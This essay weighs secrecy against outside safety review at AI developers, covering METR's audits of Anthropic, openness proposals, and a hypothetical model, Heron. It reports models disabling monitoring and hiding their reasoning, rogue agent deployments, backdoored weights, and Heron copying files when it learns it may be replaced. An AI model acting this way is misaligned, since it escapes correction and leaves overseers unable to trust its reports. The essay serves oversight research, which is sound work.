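Some early evidence suggests that models sometimes resist oversight. Harris and Harris cite tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 model had reason to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 2 per cent of cases. At that rate, a tester who ran the test ten times would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. But the company could run the test thousands of times automatically without telling anyone new about the project, so outsiders would add more by thinking of different tests.

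Later models appear to be better at hiding their reasoning, and one researcher told Mills that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, a larger review would help mainly while people could still catch the models hiding their reasoning.

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that an AI system with something to hide would have its own reason to want few people to know about the project. It might advise its users to keep the project secret, and they might well agree, since they would already have commercial and security reasons for secrecy. This possibility is reason enough for a company not to let its model help decide who may examine it.

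A large review also produces false alarms. If 10,000 researchers each sent one mistaken warning a year, each member of a 30-person team would have to read about 333 of them, or more than one every working day. A correct warning could easily be missed. The company would need people who knew enough about the model to sort the correct warnings from the mistaken ones.

### Kokotajlo's compromise

Kokotajlo used to think of openness as a spectrum from publishing everything to complete secrecy. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the models and challenge the safety case, while the company kept the weights away from terrorists.

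Kokotajlo suggests that chief executives should promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies should accept reporting rules that would make the promise hard to break. Once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, its developer would publish its best internal results on every important measure. At least 10,000 outside researchers could use every model still in use inside the company, through a closely monitored API. The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Its employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission.

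He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to safety work. He is less confident in the particular measures than in his general argument, and accepts that dangerous people would learn some things sooner.

Readers asked how a company could stop 10,000 researchers from misusing a powerful model. One answer was that 10,000 is far fewer than the millions who use a public model. The company could also limit each researcher's usage, screen every request automatically, and have staff read about one conversation in a thousand. Monitoring is harder when researchers want a version without safeguards, because a legitimate test of whether the model will help build a weapon looks much like a real attempt to build one.

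The company would also have to assume that anything it showed all 10,000 researchers would become public. Even at the yearly leak rate that Grimes calculated for the FBI case, the chance of at least one leak would be 91 per cent. A leak would matter little if the researchers saw only the model's answers. Kokotajlo clearly wants the weights guarded, but his compromise doesn't settle what to do about a fact like Heron's penalty, which might have to be included in a public safety case and might be useful to a competitor.

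Bostrom had reached a similar compromise eight years earlier by considering each kind of openness separately. He worried most about openness that would let more competitors catch up just before someone built superintelligence.

| What a project could share | Bostrom | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and research methods | Mostly harmless early on, but could tighten the race near the end | No general release; weights stay guarded |
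| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, unless they reveal too much else | Publish the safety case and invite criticism |
| What the systems can do | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Publish, including results for internal models |
| Goals and how the project is run | Generally good, and may build trust between rivals | Let the public watch and criticise major decisions |

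Bostrom and Kokotajlo differ mainly about disclosing capabilities. Bostrom notes that some people would rather disclose them only to selected audiences, and that a government could more easily take over a company if it knew what the company had built. Kokotajlo wants the public to know because he doesn't trust either the company or the White House to use the information well on its own.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* proposes less disclosure than Kokotajlo does. Companies would disclose the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models and their policies for deciding when to build larger ones, but not everything about the models. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would help the public know whether companies were following their policies. Companies would reveal fewer secrets under this proposal, but outsiders would be checking a company's conduct more than its models.

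### What rivals would learn

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now believes they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, just as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing. He adds that the arguments in a safety case would not help anyone build a model faster.

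His reply is most convincing for facts that are hard to hide. According to Harris and Harris, every expert they asked agreed that a national superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal. They also think Washington should assume that China already knows all the American companies' algorithmic secrets. They base this on the judgement of interviewees, many of them anonymous. If it is true, the Chinese government would learn little from the publication of those secrets, though other people could learn a great deal.

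Some of Kokotajlo's best evidence comes from the people most worried about spies. The case for openness about training methods depends partly on how bad security is at the moment. If companies improved their security as much as Harris and Harris want, his reply would be weaker, because publication would reveal things that spies could no longer get.

One reader argued that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a company that published its internal results would show domestic rivals which research directions worked and help them raise money. Rivals could also train their own models on the answers the company gave to researchers. The reader thought the disagreement might depend on how much this would speed up the rivals.

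Another reader replied that one should ask what would happen if every company had to disclose, because a single company will rarely want to disclose alone. People in the industry and investors already have a fair idea of what rivals are doing, whereas the public can dismiss rumours as hype. On this view, the main issue is whether companies spend more on safety when their domestic competitors are further behind. The first reader added that careful companies may also be better at keeping secrets, in which case a disclosure rule would hurt them more than reckless ones.

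Anthropic evidently thinks that disclosure could help its rivals. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described this as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement. That is much better than having to trust Anthropic's alone, but it is not the public criticism Kokotajlo wants. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the evidence secret, so its decision does little to show that disclosure would have made anyone less safe.

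Bostrom explains why a speed-up could matter for safety. Suppose a project finishes a powerful system and needs another six months to make it controllable. If its closest rival is a year behind, it can stop and do the work. If several rivals are two months behind, one of them may go ahead without doing that work, so the project risks losing its lead if it stops. A safeguard that makes a system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

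On these numbers, a disclosure that saves a rival two months does little harm when the leader is a year ahead, because the leader still has ten months. It does the most harm when the leader is seven months ahead, because the remaining five are too few for six months of safety work. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, no American company could spend six months on safety without losing its lead, whether or not it published anything. It would need an agreement with its rivals to get that time, and Kokotajlo also thinks that a serious slowdown would have to be international.

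### Security as a condition of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for security in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he points out that a terrorist group or hostile state that stole a model's weights could ignore every safeguard its maker had added. Even if ten thousand reviewers had approved the model because a filter reliably blocked questions about nerve agents, the thief would run it without the filter, and their review would give no protection against the stolen copy.

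Theft would also take away time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would let a project take an extra six months to make a superintelligent system safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. He most fears that China will steal a model that can do AI research just as such models begin to improve one another quickly. Both sides would then have the same model, and each would have a reason to skip precautions before the other did. Bostrom worries that publishing research openly would have a similar effect.

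Isolation can protect against the model as well as against spies. Aschenbrenner recommends testing a dangerous system on computers with no outside connection. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the kind of accident he had in mind, though on a much smaller scale.

Harris and Harris add the risk of sabotage. A former Israeli intelligence operative told them that the worst outcome would be an American superintelligence with a Chinese or Russian backdoor in its weights, perhaps planted by tampering with the training data. Reviewers could find that the model behaved perfectly and approve it, even though an enemy could control it. Harris and Harris conclude that "control problems and security problems aren't separable". A review is worth much less if the reviewers can't be sure that nobody has altered the model, the data or their test results.

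Aschenbrenner wanted strict limits on who knew a training method. In 2024, he said, thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough and somewhat more needed the basic idea. He compared AI companies with Wall Street trading firms, whose staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly do not. The comparison supports his claim that a company can keep such secrets, but it is less relevant to safety review, because a trading firm that fools itself loses its own money and finds out fairly soon.

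He also describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would absorb too many neutrons for a reactor. With no published result to check against, the Germans chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed their project. That is probably too strong, since German scientists had also decided they could not finish a bomb in time for the war.

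The story is a good argument for secrecy, but it also shows a drawback. Fermi's silence worked because Bothe had made a mistake and nobody who knew better would tell him. A secret AI project is in Bothe's position whenever it makes a mistake. Its rivals might have the measurement that would correct the mistake, but they don't know what the project is doing and have no reason to help.

The security-first position is right that a project that cannot guard its weights is unsafe, but a project that can guard them may still be unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project with lax security and broad review has a 50 per cent chance of a disastrous theft and a 10 per cent chance of missing a disastrous flaw. If the two risks are independent, the project avoids both 45 per cent of the time. The result is the same if strict secrecy cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent but raises the chance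 of missing the flaw to 50 per cent. A project with a 20 per cent chance of each avoids both 64 per cent of the time.

Whether a project could reach that middle position depends on how much security slows down or shrinks the review. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that AI companies are far from being able to stop the most capable states, and that becoming able to would slow safety research a lot. Vetting would also exclude qualified researchers who could have reviewed the project's models. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American companies were born abroad. Harris and Harris want a faster way to clear foreign experts, but admit that vetting forces a trade-off between security and talent.

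Aschenbrenner answers that stricter security is worth slower research. He would rather the United States keep an advantage that grows at 90 per cent of its present speed than have China steal all of it. This argument holds if stricter security slows safety work and other research equally. But it may slow safety work more, because reviewers have to look across compartments. If so, the project will have done less safety work by the time it reaches dangerous capabilities than it would have under looser security.

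### One project or several

Some people who want better security favour merging the Western companies' most advanced work into a single project. This project could give more of the field's experts access to its secret work without worrying that they worked for a competitor, but it would have no competitors left to criticise it.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how merging Western projects would affect security. A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to attack and would probably get more government help. But it would also be a more attractive target, so China might attack sooner and harder, before the defences were ready. A very large project could even have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

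If three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. Merging them into one project would reduce that risk unless the project's own chance of theft was 27 per cent or higher, which is possible if it attracted much stronger attacks. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to steal the weights and would have even more reason to try.

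The effect on safety is just as uncertain. Companies would no longer race one another, although teams inside the project might. China might respond by speeding up. An American government that had merged its companies to win might find it politically harder to pause near the end, even with a larger lead.

Researchers at Forethought think merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They might notice, for example, that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person. A single project could have formal checks instead, but its leaders could abandon them later. The researchers are very unsure, and think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

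### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute between Kokotajlo and his critics concerns facts that nobody has measured well. They disagree about how much a rival gains from a published test result, how often outsiders find dangers that insiders miss, and whether a company can keep its methods from China at all. A company could study the second question by planting a hidden flaw in a model, giving 30 of its own reviewers full access and 1,000 outsiders monitored access, and comparing what they found. If the outsiders rarely found anything the insiders had missed, Kokotajlo's case for wide access would be much weaker, at least for flaws like the planted one.

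Even with better evidence, people could still disagree about openness. Bostrom shows that a person's view of it can depend on how much they favour people alive today. Nearly 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could prevent most deaths, even a short delay in developing it would mean many preventable deaths. Someone who cares mainly about living people might therefore welcome openness that speeds up research, while someone who gives future generations equal weight would care much more about whether openness changed the risk of extinction.

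Forethought raises a different question of values, which is whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China to AGI but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Harris and Harris put the American lead first because they consider a superintelligence under Xi Jinping the most dangerous outcome for anyone worried about concentrated power. Weighing either pair of risks also involves factual guesses, but people who agreed on every probability could still choose differently.

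Kokotajlo's title calls secret training unethical as well as unsafe, and it could be unethical even if it produced a safe system. If the small group built a system that did exactly what its members wanted, he says, they might be able to take over the government, or use the system to avoid a trial for their earlier recklessness. He hopes they would share their power instead, but he does not think everyone else should have to rely on that. Even a perfect safety review would not answer this objection, because it would only confirm that the system obeyed its owners.

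## What reviewers are shown at AI developers today

Kokotajlo wanted 10,000 outside researchers to test the models that companies use internally. For now, a company's own staff do most of this work. The best-documented outside reviewer is METR, which has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has sent only a few people at a time. METR usually publishes the terms of its access, so its reviews are a fair test of whether an outsider can check secret evidence.

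### Reviewers who work for the company

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote what was in effect a safety case about sabotage by its models. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, for example by hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the argument in parallel. The team's job is to look for ways the company's alignment work could fail.

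Anthropic showed METR the internal team's draft without redactions and prepared an edited version for the public, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The internal team agreed that the risk was very low but doubted parts of the argument. Its members could ask colleagues questions more easily than METR could, but they were also judging their employer's work.

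Neither review could have delayed the models' release. METR's official review began on 20 August 2025, after Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May and Opus 4.1 in early August. The Stress-Testing Team could object to a release but not veto it. Under the company's policy at the time, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy made the final decision.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from several parts of the company. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the group reads reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a board committee can delay a release over a safety concern, but the committee's members depend on staff to tell them about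 such concerns. OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work in August 2026, which may have changed who writes the reports that the advisory group reads.

Google DeepMind assigned safety review to councils of senior staff. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reached one of the listed danger thresholds, the company would not release it generally until the appropriate council had found the safety case adequate. On paper, this gave the councils more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the company's chief operating officer co-chaired one of the councils, so at least one person judging safety cases had a stake in the release. Outsiders rarely learn how often any of these bodies has objected to a model, or what happened when it did.

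### Staff who use unreleased models

Many more employees use unreleased models than formally review them. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR plotted each internal model's capability against the date when most employees could use it. *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton's November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used this chart to compare internal and public models from late February to late September. On average, the internal models were about 5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The gap was 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public Fable model.

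So most of Anthropic's staff, a much larger group than the few teams in Kokotajlo's first premise, could use these models while the public could not. Fewer people could have noticed a problem before that date, when only a smaller group had each model, and the chart does not show how long that period lasted. Staff access was also limited, since an employee who uses a model to write code may catch it lying about a failed test but won't learn from this what its training rewarded.

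Wide access has a cost in secrecy too. It probably helps to explain why so many people could describe unreleased models to Axios.

Brinton's remedy is to restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then test the same models the staff were using. A company with a model too dangerous to release would have to stop using it, as Brinton intends, but some companies might release it instead.

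### The wrong answer about training

METR's 2025 review depended on almost the same fact as the Heron example. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it would rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One was that training had never directly penalized the model for written reasoning about scheming, deception or other misbehaviour.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

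Anthropic had given a wrong answer about its own training, and it looked again because METR knew which question to ask. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since it found and reported the mistake itself. METR did this without needing the training code or the weights, but it had to know how training can teach a model to hide its reasoning, and it needed someone inside Anthropic who would check.

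The correction weakened one of the report's three main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn not to write down bad aims, which is much easier than planning a deception. It also pointed out that Anthropic had penalized the cheating it caught in order to train the model not to cheat on its tasks. A model trained this way could learn either to stop cheating or to avoid revealing it. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage.

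The exchange improved other parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of which were new.

METR could do much less to verify the facts. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it finished the review. That person's account broadly matched Anthropic's, but one employee can hardly confirm a list of claims about how a large company trained a model. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4. It mostly checked whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from facts Anthropic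 had supplied.

Readers can see the questions on METR's list but not the answers. They can also see where Anthropic cut its own report, because it marked each cut. METR compared the full and cut versions and found the cuts reasonable, including those on how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. One important cut covered the grounds for being sure that the newer models were not dramatically more capable than the older ones. METR asked for a public summary of it, and Anthropic added some details. Anthropic also read METR's review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

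Anthropic later described, in the document released with its Haiku 4.5 model, how it had dealt with training pressure on the reasoning of several models, including Opus 4. Such information can be a trade secret, as it was for Heron, but Anthropic chose to make it public.

### Two reviews that leaned on the public

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote another sabotage report, about Claude Opus 4.6, and gave METR the unredacted version. METR pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the company had missed in its own alignment assessment, and suspected there was more. It also thought the model might have recognised some of the tests, which would make the good results less reassuring. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

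METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in the staff survey behind its February risk report on AI doing research. In a survey of 20 people, that would move the result by five percentage points. Someone with only the published summary could not have found the error. METR had several other objections to the survey, but its larger objection was that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. On the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low.

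Readers had less evidence to go on than in 2025. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on particular redactions, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave this evidence out. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, a report written as a summary from the start doesn't show readers that something is missing or roughly where.

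In both reviews METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. It would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used it for weeks without a major incident. It accepted the low risk from automated research partly because nobody had publicly reported the model taking over a key field. An unreleased model has no such record, so to be equally confident, a reviewer would have to see more secret evidence than METR saw in these cases or run more tests of its own.

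### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's February and March 2026 exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI concerned unreleased models. It was also the first in which METR reviewed whole companies instead of a particular model or report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could not approve or reject the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

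METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The report is much less useful for judging any one company. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the participants, so readers can't tell which had the weakest protections. They also can't tell whether METR corrected a company's beliefs about itself, as it did in 2025. The private reports may contain such corrections.

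A company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it left before approving the use of its information. If five companies took part and one left after getting alarming results, readers would see a fairly calm report naming four companies and wouldn't know there had been a fifth. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, but the terms would have hidden it if it had. Companies could also have information removed or made anonymous, and METR noted this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

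METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Letting companies leave silently may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part. It would be harder to justify in a regular exercise, because people would notice if a company that had promised to take part every year dropped out.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got its deepest access later that year, when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on the computing used in each kind of training, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

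Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this arrangement as "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

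This access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

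The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. That mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. METR's own estimate of the speedup was about 2, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

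Readers could check and dispute much of the estimate without seeing confidential information. METR published its analysis of AECI scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

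Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report's public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold.

Readers had much less information for judging whether the acceleration would continue. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

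METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers lose little by trusting METR's interpretation when the data are clear, but other experts would have been most useful for this ambiguous evidence because they might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

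The review had some value despite the redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the access seems to have changed some minds. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. Members of Congress could then read the evidence and, if they kept it secret, Anthropic's competitors would not see it.

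### What METR needs from the companies

METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the four-company exercise. This dependence was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it also made METR slower to challenge redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." METR stands by its conclusions.

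Leaving out claims one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, but a reviewer who expects to need the company's help next year may ask for stronger proof of a borderline criticism than of a borderline compliment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was true of a voluntary pilot. Anthropic has since signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, so it now has more reason to keep an evaluator, though it can still choose which one.

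Money is a smaller problem than access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, and METR took no payment for the November assessment. But Anthropic gave METR free tokens, meaning free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Other companies have also given METR tokens and access. METR could probably pay for tokens with donations, but donations could not buy it access to an unreleased model.

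In each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found faults in the argument but agreed that the risk was low. A fair reviewer would write such reviews if the risk really was low, but so would a reviewer reluctant to upset the company. The detailed criticisms count against the second explanation, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have reported the miscounted survey answer or the 1.97. But they don't show whether METR would publish a finding that the risk was high, since it has not yet had to.

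*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recommends publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Scientists would still have to trust that a reviewer was not lying, but they could judge hard questions for themselves and tell a careful reviewer from an overly friendly one. Cotra adds that AI companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. An evaluator's secret report to one company therefore does little to improve safety at the others.

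Cotra also doubts that evaluators should mainly check companies' claims at present, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather they investigate open questions about risk. METR's work in the autumn of 2026 was closer to this than its review of the 2025 sabotage report was. She accepts that evaluators would have to redact some trade secrets. Six weeks after her essay, METR had to publish its November assessment without most of its best evidence.

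Deeper access also makes the reviewer more attractive to thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to send requests to public models, and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May someone systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Both incidents came before METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, where its staff saw training data and forecasts that a rival would value far more. Less of this material will be on METR's own systems if its staff do most of the work on equipment that Anthropic supplied, but they will still remember what they saw when they review another company.

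## Ways to admit more reviewers without giving secrets more ways out

A project that wants more reviewers has to decide how much secret knowledge each will leave with. It can tell them less, choose people who already know part of the secret, or have a machine read the secret and then wipe its memory.

The Heron example can serve to compare the options. Suppose the company has used Heron for two months to write code on its own servers. An engineer notices that Heron has twice copied files into a folder nobody asked it to use, and that its written reasoning mentions neither copy. The company must decide whether to keep using the model. Three things are wrong, and nobody knows about any of them yet:

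- A monitoring gap: the team that watches Heron relies on its written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and does not know that training penalised suspicious reasoning.
- A penalty bug: the twelve people who trained Heron think the penalty affected one training task in a thousand, but a programming mistake made it affect one in ten.
- A hidden trigger: Heron copies files whenever it finds a document about replacing it with a newer model. Nobody taught it to do this, and no record mentions it.

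Two teams would have to talk to each other to find the monitoring gap, but all the evidence of the penalty bug is in one compartment. Only tests or luck can reveal the trigger.

### Open discussion behind a fence

Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium let scientists at Los Alamos hear about work outside their own groups. At Heron's company, the twelve would tell the forty reviewers and, say, ten people from the monitoring team what training had rewarded and penalised. They would leave out the exact settings and how much computing the method saved.

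Someone from the monitoring team would probably notice the gap before the talk ended. The bug would remain, because the speakers would leave out the number, which they had wrong anyway. The trigger might come up if the engineer mentioned the copied files and someone else remembered a similar case.

If there is one leak a year per 500 people, a rate invented for illustration, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 2.4 per cent with twelve people to 11.7 per cent with 62. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks to training methods, and a company could do less to prevent these than Los Alamos, which was isolated. The method is therefore much better suited to sharing the one sentence about the penalty than the full recipe. It also depends on people being willing to contradict the twelve in front of fifty colleagues.

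### A panel that can enter any compartment

A standing panel would have the right to enter every compartment but would do so only when it had a reason. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something close to this for a hypothetical project in which the US government has taken control of AGI development. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have legal power to forbid training a larger model or using a new one for research. The technical teams would present a safety case at checkpoints, such as before a model is deployed internally or given more permissions, and the model could go forward only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If that meant two-thirds of a five-member board, any two members could stop the model from going forward.

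Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors who work on site. That may be too little under a need-to-know rule, because the board might have no right to ask the twelve how they trained Heron. The law creating the board would have to explicitly give it a right of entry to every compartment, including any it had not heard of.

With that right, the panel could ask the monitoring team what it relied on, then ask the twelve whether training could have made that unreliable. Those two conversations would expose the gap. Finding the bug would take longer, because someone would have to compare the training records with what the twelve believed. The panel would have no particular advantage in finding the trigger.

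If five panel members learned the training method, the yearly leak risk would rise from 2.4 to 3.3 per cent. Spies would also be especially interested in people who could enter every compartment. The panel could reduce this risk by sending one or two members into each compartment and having them tell the others only their conclusions.

Managers may still refuse to let the panel in. The record of a refusal needs only the compartment's codeword, the date, the name of the person who refused and the general reason, so people outside the compartment can read it. If the White House had kept such a record for its surveillance programme, investigators could have learned how often Ashcroft asked for his deputy to be admitted. An appeal should go to someone who does not run the project, and it needs a deadline because a manager who expects to lose may delay.

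American nuclear safety has partial precedents. The Energy Department must let the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board into its weapons plants and answer the board's recommendations, but may reject them. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the matter to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the panel's decision. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a similar process for the AGI project, with a surrogate who argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. The surrogate would do little to protect that anonymity if the objection contained a fact that only twelve people knew.

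Her plan also covers the hours before a panel can meet. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once through a designated contact, a power similar to the one Toyota gives its production-line workers. The contact would have no dealings with the model, so the model could not persuade them to let the run continue. A pause of more than an hour would need approval from increasingly senior people. If the company extended the rule to models already in use, the engineer could stop Heron because of two copied files, without knowing anything about its training. A saboteur could use the rule too, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the approval requirement would limit the damage.

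Choosing the members may be the hardest part. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against picking people for their general record in machine learning, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. But the survey also found that familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how the experts saw the risk. Choosing members for that knowledge would therefore partly select for a particular verdict, so a panel also needs some members who know the arguments and are not persuaded by them.

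### Borrowing reviewers from other compartments

The monitoring team and the twelve each have half the information needed to see the gap. The company could close the gap by sending one person from the monitoring team to spend a day with the twelve. This would not require hiring or vetting anyone. But one more person would know how the company trained Heron, and if that person were a spy, they could steal from two compartments. RAND's strictest level of protection would forbid the visit for that reason.

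A company could not do this for every pair of compartments. If it had 20 compartments with one reviewer each, and each reviewer visited one new compartment every three months, covering all 190 pairs would take almost two and a half years. By then each reviewer would know about nine or ten compartments besides their own, which would defeat most of the purpose of separating them.

The safety case can show which visits matter. When one team's claim depends on another team's work, someone from the first team should visit the second and check that work. For example, the monitoring team claims that Heron's written reasoning reveals its plans. Whether that is true depends on how the company trained Heron, so a visit to the training team would be among the most important. The monitoring team would not need to visit the people who design the company's cooling systems, because its claim does not depend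 on their work.

A borrowed reviewer is unlikely to find the bug unless she knows how to read training records. She may also go easy on the twelve if one of them will be reviewing her team next month. Segrè's visit to Oak Ridge shows how much a person from another compartment can notice, but he went there to solve a different problem. No leading AI company has been shown to regularly exchange reviewers between teams.

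### A safety case with few secrets in it

Heron's safety case might contain four claims: that Heron cannot send data off the company's servers, that a separate program checks every command, that Heron's written reasoning shows what it plans to do, and that staff can shut it down within a minute. Only the claim about reasoning depends on the secret training method. The company can show all forty reviewers the evidence for the other three, and can also show it to outsiders if doing so would not help an attacker.

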